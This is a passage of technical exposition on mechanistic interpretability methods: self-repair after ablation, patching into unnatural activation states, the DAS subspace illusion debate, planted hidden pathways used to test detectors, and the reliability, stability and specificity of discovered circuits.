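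Of 81 later units, 68 had a response reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Responses tended to be larger in units whose input weights better matched the core's output direction, which supports the claim that the connection exists before any ablation. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the change.

The law covers one task, one answer position and doses between −1 and 1. Beyond −1 the response levels off. The units came from a search for weights that raise or lower words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical. Lines fitted to three doses explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variance at two new doses in between. A quadratic curve predicted the responses at those doses better, so the evidence supports a smooth response more than an exactly straight one.

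In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed the law, all as counterweights, and five of the seven were backup name movers. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe the same backup heads as dormant spares that take over. Removing the three name movers raised the backup heads' combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Holding the backup heads at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so their response did support the answer.

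Three invented units show which observation would settle the matter. Each entry is the unit's contribution to the right answer.

| Unit | Dose 1 | Dose 0.75 | Dose 0.5 | Dose 0.25 | Dose 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops opposing | −1 | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Switches on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Takes over gradually | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

An ablation compares only the first and last doses, so it cannot distinguish the three units, whose contributions all rise by 1 between those doses. The doses in between show which unit is the switch. The other two units have the same slope, so only their contributions at dose 1 show whether either was opposing the answer before the ablation.

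By this standard, both accounts are partly right about GPT-2 small. The backup heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, so as a group they were neither dormant nor opposing the answer. Their response also grew as Gong and colleagues removed more name movers. This looks like a gradual takeover, which is compatible with a negative $\gamma$. Head 10.7 fits the release account much better. Its $\gamma$ of −0.89 was seven times as large as any other head's, and it lowers the right name's score in the intact model.

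A switch is harder to rule out for single prompts, because Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to averages over hundreds of statement pairs. If a unit switched on at a different dose for each pair, the average would still be a smooth curve. Testing for a switch would therefore require measuring the response on each prompt separately.

### Repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models trained on the same data. They ablated enough name-copying heads to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, then repeated the test while holding some of the heads that responded at their original outputs. The table shows results for four of the models.

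| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with backup and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The two smallest models fully compensated for the loss from the ablation and ended slightly above their original scores. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about two thirds of the loss reached the output.

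Much of the difference comes from suppression. In the intact 410M model, the suppression heads lower the logit difference by about 1.1, a quarter of its size, and an ablation can remove most of this suppression. In the 12B model they lower it by only 0.2. Backup heads still matter there, since holding them fixed increased the damage by 0.30. But the direct contributions of all the attention heads outside the ablated and suppression groups rose by only 0.07 in total. Gupta and colleagues suggest that changes in different heads may partly cancel, but they have not tested whether this explains the weaker repair in larger models.

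On indirect-object sentences, the only task measured, a single ablation is a better guide to a head's direct contribution in the larger models than in the small ones researchers usually study. This may not hold for other tasks. The effect on the output also depends on which heads respond. Most of the response came from one backup head in the 1B model and from 34 in the 12B model.

### Finding the components that compensate

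Partial repair interferes less with a circuit search than with a measurement of one component's effect. Rushing and Nanda point out that the most important heads usually stand out even when their effects shrink. Borderline components are easier to miss, and so are the backup components that compensate for the ablation.

One remedy is to ablate suspected backups together with the primary components. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that ablating the name movers and the eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. This remedy works only if the analyst already knows which heads to include.

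Their method, conditional co-ablation, finds candidates by ranking components again after removing the primary ones:

1. Choose the primary set, such as the three name movers.
2. Ablate each remaining head in the intact model and measure the size of the change in the output.
3. Remove the primary set, ablate each remaining head again and measure the further change.
4. Rank the heads by the second measurement minus the first.

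The score is the increase in a component's effect after the ablation, so a backup whose effect grows from 0.1 to 0.9 scores 0.8. An important head can still score 0 if its effect is 1.0 both before and after.

Gong and colleagues tested how well the ranking picked out the eight known backups among 141 heads. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. Single ablations scored 0.60, and the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers gave 0.76, and conditional co-ablation gave 0.94. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads, chosen so that removing them did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage.

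The 0.94 partly reflects how the test was set up. Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by their effects after the name movers were ablated, which is close to what the new method measures. Results without such labels are weaker. Across 12 tests on four kinds of mechanism, the ranking agreed with independently measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

To measure a component's direct contribution without repair, an analyst can hold later components and the normalisation factor at their original values, as path patching holds other heads fixed. This measures less than ablation does, because it leaves out the component's effects through later parts of the network.

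### When patching and ablation disagree without repair

A component can look important under patching and unimportant under ablation even when no other component compensates for its removal. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves this for an idealised network in which components add to a score without affecting one another, and the sign of the score determines the decision.

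Let $\beta\alpha(x)$ be a component's contribution to the score on input $x$, where $\alpha(x)$ is its activation. Patching its activation from input $x_A$ into a run on $x_B$ changes the score by $\beta[\alpha(x_A) - \alpha(x_B)]$, whereas deleting the component changes it by $-\beta\alpha(x_B)$. The patching effect depends on the difference between the two activations, while the deletion effect depends only on the activation on $x_B$, so neither effect limits the size of the other.

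Suppose the score is 0.5 plus the contributions of three components. Each contributes 1 on $x_A$ and −0.5 on $x_B$.

| Run on $x_B$ | Score |
|---|---|
| No intervention | −1 |
| Any one component patched from $x_A$ | 0.5 |
| Any one component deleted | −0.5 |
| All three components deleted | 0.5 |

Patching any one component flips the decision, but deleting any one does not. Deleting a component moves the score by exactly 0.5, the size of its direct contribution, so $D - H$ is zero and there is no self-repair, though an analyst might mistake the unchanged decision for it.

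Components in real transformers affect one another, and the idealised model is less accurate when these interactions are larger. Across 39 ablations in small transformers that Khemais trained, the size of the interactions had a rank correlation of −0.83 with the accuracy of the idealised model's predictions.

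## When an intervention puts the network in an unnatural state

A natural state is a pattern of activations that a network reaches on ordinary inputs without any intervention. Patching can create a pattern that the network never reaches by itself, even when every value in it comes from a real input. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its natural states fill the disc

$$u_1^2 + u_2^2 \le 1.$$

The states (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are both natural. If an analyst copies the first neuron's value from the first state into the second, the result is (0.9, 0.9). Its squared length is 1.62, so it lies outside the disc.

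Suppose a later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 + u_2 - 1.5)$. Inside the disc, $u_1 + u_2$ is never more than $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so the neuron outputs 0 on every ordinary input. In the patched state it outputs 0.3, which may change the network's output. The analyst would then be measuring a mechanism that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs.

### How common unnatural states are

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that patching neurons is guaranteed to produce a natural state only if the natural states include every combination of the values that the neurons take separately. With two neurons, natural states that fill a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition, but natural states that fill a disc don't. Neurons in real layers are usually correlated, so enough patches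 will produce an unnatural state.

Grant and colleagues also measured this divergence for three common methods. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they tested adding the difference between two groups' average activations, and separately tested replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. They also repeated the Alpaca experiment with distributed alignment search (DAS). In all three tests, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. The methods' conclusions may still be right, because some divergence has no effect on the network.

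### Harmless and harmful divergence

The simplest harmless case is a change that the next weight matrix maps to zero. If $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, so adding $v$ to the activation $h$ does not affect any later layer that receives only $Wh$. A change can also be harmless if it alters only a value's size and the later layers use only its sign.

Divergence is harmful when it produces the expected answer through a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues give an example with four input values $(a, b, c, d)$ and three units:

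$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d - 0.5), \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(b - 0.5), \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - c - d).$$

The network answers "A" if the units' sum is positive and "B" otherwise. The natural states for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). To turn B into A, the analyst adds the average A state minus the average B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

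| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to A, but the first works only through unit 3, which is inactive in all four natural states. Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched state to the nearest point between the two A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the sum is 0 and the effect disappears. However, a point halfway between two natural states isn't necessarily natural itself, and the move also removes the effect of the second patch, which worked through a unit that the network normally uses for A.

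A hidden pathway can also have side effects that the analyst's test inputs don't reveal. When Grant and colleagues added a third answer, C, the activity in unit 3 moved the network closer to answering C. The patched network still answered A in some contexts but answered C in others, even though those contexts alone would not have produced C.

### The subspace patching illusion

DAS is especially exposed to this problem because it searches for whatever direction gives the right answer after a swap. To work, the direction must differ between the two inputs and must affect the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a direction can get these two properties from unrelated parts:

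1. A disconnected part differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output.
2. A dormant part can affect the output but has the same value on both inputs.
3. The patch measures the difference between the inputs along the combined direction, and this difference comes from the disconnected part.
4. It then moves the activation along the whole direction, which changes the dormant part and so the output.

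The toy network copies its input $x$ to the output. It has three hidden units, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and computes $y = 2h_2 + h_3$. Here $h_1$ is disconnected from the output, $h_2$ is dormant (always 0), and $h_3$ carries the input to the output. The table shows the results of patching from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$.

| Patched | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
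| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone has no effect, but patching along their diagonal works as well as patching $h_3$. The parasite features described earlier also rely on a disconnected part, but in their case the network normally uses the other part.

MLP blocks have many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each block's last matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position signal of the indirect-object task in the MLP block of layer 8 and, separately, in the residual stream after that layer. The MLP block lies between the S-inhibition heads, which write the signal, and the name movers, which read it, but it contributes very little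 to the task.

| Patched | Logit difference removed | Answers switched to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Stream direction without the part that name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

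Patching the MLP direction removed almost half of the logit difference, although patching the whole MLP block slightly increased it. Without its component that is disconnected from the model's output, the direction lost most of its effect. The residual stream direction showed neither discrepancy.

When Makelov and colleagues replaced the block's weights with random ones and repeated the search, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. The direction therefore depends mainly on the block's position rather than its learned weights. Makelov and colleagues expect similar directions in most MLP blocks that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream.

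This may also explain why ROME can edit a fact in a layer that doesn't store it. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit had nearly the same effect as an intervention along one direction of the MLP activations. That intervention almost completely failed in the layers tested once Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the direction.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that removing the disconnected part also makes genuine directions fail. In the toy network, removing that part from the direction of $h_3$ leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so 20 per cent of the effect remains.

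This calculation depends on not rescaling the vector. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length brings the output back to 5. Rescaling therefore removes the discrepancy in this network, although Wu and colleagues write that it makes the discrepancy larger. The diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$ also passes the rescaled test, because the network has only one output and the remaining part always points along the output weights. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. The test can distinguish between directions in an MLP block because the block outputs 768 numbers.

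Their more general objection is harder to answer. Natural activations usually vary in some directions that the next matrix ignores, so an accurate description of a distributed signal will often include a disconnected part. One can also read the toy network as computing $x - x + x$, with two signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues agree that rotating the axes makes their illusory direction look genuine. They consider cancelling signals unlikely in GPT-2, partly because of the result with random weights and partly because such signals would have to exist in so many blocks.

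The two groups also disagree about the size of the effect. Wu and colleagues consider switching 4.2 per cent of answers a failure to find anything, since they saw about 85 per cent in Alpaca. They add that an intervention could halve the logit difference by moving a probability as little as from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2's average logit difference on this task was about 3.3, so removing 46.7 per cent lowers it by roughly 1.5, which is substantial for one component.

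Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, and such a direction may only return the other prompt's answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many facts and testing on new ones. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper. In that version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) report that the effect seems strongest when a search overfits a small data set.

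Both groups accept that such directions exist, but Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard their existence as a fact about distributed representations. The groups disagreed about how often these directions mislead analysts. This was hard to settle because nobody knew which successful patches in a real model had worked through the wrong mechanism.

### Planting hidden pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

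$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u^\top x - b),$$

where $x$ is the input to a later MLP block, $u$ is a fixed direction, and $b$ is slightly above the highest value of $u^\top x$ on any test prompt. Like the neuron outside the disc, the unit is silent until an intervention pushes the network past its natural range.

Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations. The tasks were to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and between "he" and "she" after "The king from Paris said that". A wrong-mechanism success is an intervention that gives the expected answer only while the planted pathways are switched on.

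The researchers built four kinds of pathway. One used new units, one drove a single existing neuron, and one drove 64 existing neurons. The fourth, called in-range, drove 128 neurons but kept each one within its natural range, so only the combination of activations was unnatural.

Liu and Chen tested whether a wrong mechanism can be detected by measuring how far the patched activation is from natural ones. They scored several distance measures by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing. Distance to the nearest natural activation had an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task, so wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activation can be enough to trigger a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much activations normally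 vary in each direction, had an AUC of 0.28 to 0.82 across models and tasks.

Grant and colleagues had proposed isolating the unnatural part of a patched activation and adding it to natural activations to see whether the output changes. This did no better overall, with scores from 0.23 to 0.87. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for models that score answers during training, uses Mahalanobis distance and treats a distant patch as harmful if its effect is large. Genuine patches can also be distant and have large effects, so such a warning is a reason to investigate a patch but doesn't prove that it is harmful.

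### Clamping later neurons

Liu and Chen instead look at what happens after the intervention. Their measure, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), takes three steps:

1. Record each later MLP neuron's range on natural prompts with the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1 per cent at each end.
2. Repeat the intervention, but clamp every later neuron to its range, layer by layer.
3. Measure how much of the preference for the answer disappears.

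$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(LD)\,(LD - LD_{clamped})\big)}{\text{median natural } |LD|}$$

Here $LD$ is the logit difference after the intervention. If $LD$ falls from 4 to 1 under clamping, and the typical natural value is 3, HPC is 1. If the later layers do not respond to a change, HPC is 0.

The table gives AUCs for identifying wrong-mechanism successes. "Visible" covers the first three kinds of pathway, which push single neurons outside their ranges. The last column is for a version of HPC that first moves each later layer's activations towards similar natural patterns.

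| Model and task | Nearest natural activation, visible | HPC, visible | HPC, in-range | HPC with natural patterns, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, pronouns | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small, verbs | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, pronouns | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, verbs | 0.50–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
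| Pythia-6.9B, verbs | 0.60–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verbs | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The high scores for visible pathways are partly a result of the test's design. A new planted unit's natural range contains only zero, so clamping switches it off, which is almost the same operation that defines a wrong-mechanism success. The in-range pathways are a fairer test, and no version of HPC detects them reliably. On the Qwen pronoun task, both versions in the table did worse than guessing.

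### Searches that find hidden pathways

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the models with planted pathways. In every model, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task got most of their effect from visible pathways. On the verb task, the share was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2 small but 47 to 76 per cent in Qwen. The planted pathway was often easier for DAS to use than the model's own mechanism, so a high interchange intervention accuracy doesn't show which of the two DAS found.

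They then excluded the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. On the pronoun task, DAS still succeeded on 12 to 26 per cent of GPT-2's prompts when visible pathways were present, but it always worked mainly through those pathways. These successes are not evidence of a second, independent representation.

Penalising unnatural activity in later layers helped ordinary DAS. On GPT-2's pronoun task, it cut the share of successes that relied mainly on visible pathways from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. The penalty didn't fix the restricted searches, whose remaining successes still came almost entirely from planted pathways. Grant and colleagues had tried a different penalty, which pulls the patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the same variable values. In the Alpaca experiment,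 this reduced divergence without lowering accuracy, but they warn that hidden pathways can remain even when divergence falls.

### Unmodified models

Planted pathways show what a detector can find, but not how often models have such pathways naturally, so Liu and Chen looked for successes with an HPC above 1 in the original models. With standard interventions, these made up at most 0.8 per cent of all successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none in Qwen. Restricted DAS succeeded fairly often in Pythia-6.9B when they excluded only a few directions. None of its 2,232 successes with the mildest restriction had an HPC above 1, so the genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions.

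Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one or four principal components excluded, about 30 per cent of restricted DAS's successes on verbs had an HPC above 1 (49 of 154 and 47 of 155), as did 12 to 14 per cent on pronouns. All of these high-HPC successes came from interventions at the last token in layer 20, and they relied on normally active neurons pushed outside their usual ranges, not on dormant ones. They are only candidates, because there is no known mechanism to check them against and clamping may cause later components to compensate.

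The low rates elsewhere are only limited evidence against wrong-mechanism successes. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80 to 94 per cent of these successes when they came through visible pathways, but at most 2.6 per cent when they came through in-range ones. It would therefore miss almost all successes through a natural pathway that relies on an unusual combination of ordinary activations. HPC also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it can miss pathways through attention or at other positions.

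### Checks an analyst can run

- Patch the whole component as well as the chosen direction. If only the direction works, the component may contain signals that normally cancel, or the patch may have created a new one.
- Remove the part of the direction that the next matrix ignores, rescale the rest to length 1, and patch again. A large drop is a warning, but not proof of an illusion.
- Repeat the search with random weights in the component, which serves the same purpose as the untrained control for alignment maps.
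- Where possible, search the residual stream instead of an MLP block. At a given token, a signal from earlier layers can't bypass the stream as it can bypass a block.
- As with any alignment map, test the direction on new kinds of input, and look for unexpected answers as well as the expected one.
- Clamp later neurons to their natural ranges, then repeat the test with natural patterns of activity. If the effect disappears, find out which neurons were responsible before claiming that the model normally works this way.

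These checks matter most for claims about a model's normal mechanism. If the aim is only to control the model's output, an intervention that works through an unnatural state may be good enough, as long as it works in the contexts where people will use it.

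## Checking whether a circuit is reliable, specific and unique

A circuit is a claim about many components at once, so it can be wrong in ways that no single intervention reveals. It might score well under only one kind of ablation, or change when the analyst picks new prompts. Its components might matter just as much for unrelated tasks, and a very different circuit might explain the behaviour equally well.

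### The score depends on the test

A circuit's faithfulness score depends partly on how the analyst measures it, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). They list six choices behind every such score:

- the units, such as attention heads, neurons or features;
- whether to ablate whole units, single edges or complete paths;
- the replacement value;
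- the token positions;
- whether to damage a clean run or restore a corrupted one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made the same six choices. Wang and colleagues described the indirect-object circuit by its connections but tested it by ablating whole heads.

These choices change what the circuit has to do. Under mean ablation over indirect-object sentences, it only has to pick the right name, whereas under zero ablation it also has to supply whatever the sentences share, such as their grammar.

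The choice between units and edges can matter even more. Suppose a search on the earlier network, with $A = X$, $B = 3A$ and $Y = A + B$, keeps every edge except the one from $A$ to $B$. If the analyst ablates only that edge, the output falls from 4 to 1. But many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any unit that has at least one edge in the circuit. Since the circuit includes the edge from $A$ to $Y$, this method also keeps the edge from $A$ to $B$, and the output stays at 4. The circuit then appears to reproduce the full output, although it lacks the edge that carries most of the effect.

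Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured this difference in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They ran ACDC, the edge-by-edge search, on a copying task with five kinds of input, and defined the core as the edges it selected for all five. In the largest model, the core's accuracy was about 12 per cent. Keeping all the outgoing edges of the core's units raised accuracy by 85 percentage points in that model and by 22 in the smallest. The complete circuits had much less room to improve, since they were already 88 to 96 per cent accurate in the four larger models.

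Those scores used corrupted activations as replacement values. With mean ablation, the same circuits got between 14 and 68 per cent right, depending on the model, and with zero ablation the circuits in the larger models fell to near chance. ACDC had also used corrupted activations to choose the edges, so the circuits scored best with the replacement method used to select them.

### Testing a circuit against chance

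In 2024, Claudia Shi and colleagues proposed statistical tests of whether a circuit is necessary, sufficient and minimal. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that many published circuits don't pass strict tests of both necessity and sufficiency.

A simple test compares the circuit with random circuits of the same size. If $T$ is the circuit's score and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the scores of $B$ random ones, the p-value is

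$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of } T_b \ge T}{B + 1}.$$

Each Pythia circuit outperformed all 100 random circuits it was compared with, for a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01. This test is easy to pass because the edges in the random circuits didn't have to connect to one another.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a harder comparison, in which the analyst repeats the whole procedure on a network that can't contain the mechanism. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis produced apparent activity related to the people's emotions, because it tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. The equivalent for a neural network is a copy with random weights. The formula is the same, but each $T_b$ now comes from running the search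 on a different random copy. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper tried this on probes rather than circuits. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. A word's vector already contains much of this information before the first layer, and the information survives a pass through random layers. There is less evidence about circuits, though Conmy and colleagues' test of an older mask method on networks with reset weights suggests a similar conclusion.

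Testing a circuit against randomised networks requires a different score, because the usual faithfulness ratio divides by the full model's preference for the right answer, which is almost zero in a randomised network. The analyst instead has to measure how closely a circuit reproduces the randomised network's own output. A low p-value then shows that the circuit fits the trained network better than would be expected by chance, but many other circuits might pass the same test.

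### How much circuits change between searches

Even with a fixed test, a search can return a different circuit each time. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced this to variation in the effects of single edges. When they measured these effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. When they estimated the effects with EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. A circuit search averages such scores and applies a cut-off, so a small change in the average can add or remove an edge.

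They then drew 100 new sets of prompts from the original set, with repeats allowed, and ran the search on each. They did this for three tasks, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56. At that score, two circuits of 100 edges each share about 72 edges.

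Newly generated prompts gave an average of 0.79, and paraphrases 0.80. Surprisingly, redrawing the old prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones did. A redrawn set is less varied because it repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37 per cent of the original prompts. This may explain part of the difference.

The search settings also mattered. In the instruction-tuned Llama, changing how the search combined scores and which replacement values it used produced a circuit whose overlap with the typical one was only 0.09. But these circuits were tiny and often reproduced the model's behaviour poorly. On the indirect-object task they had 3 to 12 edges, and their answers differed from the full model's on at least 69 per cent of prompts. Their low overlap is therefore weak evidence about how much circuits that do reproduce a behaviour would overlap.

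The Pythia circuits are better evidence because they did reproduce the behaviour. Even so, in the four larger models, circuits found by repeated searches on the same kind of input overlapped by only 0.39 to 0.59 on average.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 redrawn sets. In their experiments, none of the three ways of varying the prompts met this threshold on average. Repeated searches can also improve the result. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the edges that most of their searches selected, accuracy rose by about 5 points.

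### Does the circuit matter only for its task?

A circuit can be stable and necessary for a task simply because the model needs those components for everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests for this by ablating the circuits of other tasks. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy that task $A$ loses when the analyst ablates task $B$'s circuit. With $n$ tasks, the specificity gap of $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \ne A} \Delta_A^B.$$

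Suppose a model loses 60 points on addition when its addition circuit is removed, and an average of 55 points on addition when the circuit for some other task is removed instead. The difference is 5 points, so very little of the damage is specific to the addition circuit.

The study covered six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. It scored units with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. For the results below, each prompt's circuit was the highest-scoring 10 per cent of units, and a unit had to appear in the circuits of half of the prompts to be included in the task's circuit.

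| Units and scoring method | Share of a typical prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks changed little from prompt to prompt, but they were hardly specific to their tasks. Circuits of neurons were task-specific but shared few neurons across prompts. Sparse autoencoder features, tested in one model, behaved much like neurons.

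In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, 17 units appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. These were 14 whole MLP blocks and three attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the token that marks the start of the text. Ablating such widely shared units damages almost any task. Addition was an exception. The heads and blocks in its circuit that were not in its paired task's circuit accounted for 95 per cent of its accuracy, while ablating them reduced accuracy on the other tasks by only 25 per cent.

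The circuits depended more on the scoring method than on the task. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and blocks had an average overlap of 0.23. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

A circuit that isn't specific to one task may still be correct, since a model could well use the same components for many tasks. But such a circuit doesn't explain what distinguishes one task from another, and editing its components is likely to affect other tasks.

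### Equally good circuits in small networks

More than one circuit may pass all the checks so far. *Dead Salmons* shows this with the "or" network from the beginning, in which $A = X$, $B = X$ and $Y = A \text{ or } B$. The table gives the output of each of the four possible circuits when the analyst sets every node outside the circuit to 0.

| | No intervention | $A$ set to 1 | $B$ set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
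| Whole network | $X$ | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit $\{A, B\}$ | $X$ | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit $\{A\}$ | $X$ | 1 | $X$ |
| Circuit $\{B\}$ | $X$ | $X$ | 1 |
| Neither node | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without interventions, three of the circuits match the network exactly, so they are equally faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$. Swapping the names of the two nodes doesn't change the network, so no rule that treats the nodes alike can choose between them. The circuit is unidentifiable because more prompts wouldn't break the tie, whereas an unstable circuit may stop changing with more data.

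Setting one node at a time to 1 distinguishes the tied circuits. With $A$ set to 1, the network outputs 1 even when $X$ is 0, but the circuit $\{B\}$ outputs 0 because it leaves $A$ out. Only $\{A, B\}$ matches the network in every case. Setting $A$ to 1 is an interchange intervention because it is equivalent to copying $A$'s value from a run with $X = 1$. Adding more interventions can only rule out candidates that had fitted perfectly. It was obvious which interventions to try in this network, but in a large one, two pathways might be interchangeable on some inputs and not on others, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish them.

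In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the competing circuits in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed the exclusive "or" of two inputs using two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found that 85 did the task perfectly.

They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit. A neuron that adds two bits, for example, can be interpreted as two different gates. Its value is 0, 1 or 2, so it is an "or" gate if both 1 and 2 count as "true", and an "and" gate if only 2 does.

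These interpretations had to fit the activations on ordinary inputs, but no intervention tested them. A second search, which did use interventions, started from two algorithms for exclusive "or" and looked for groups of neurons that could hold their variables with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. It found 159 such placements, at least one for each algorithm. So although this type of intervention settles the question for the "or" network, it did not determine which algorithm this network uses or which neurons hold its variables.

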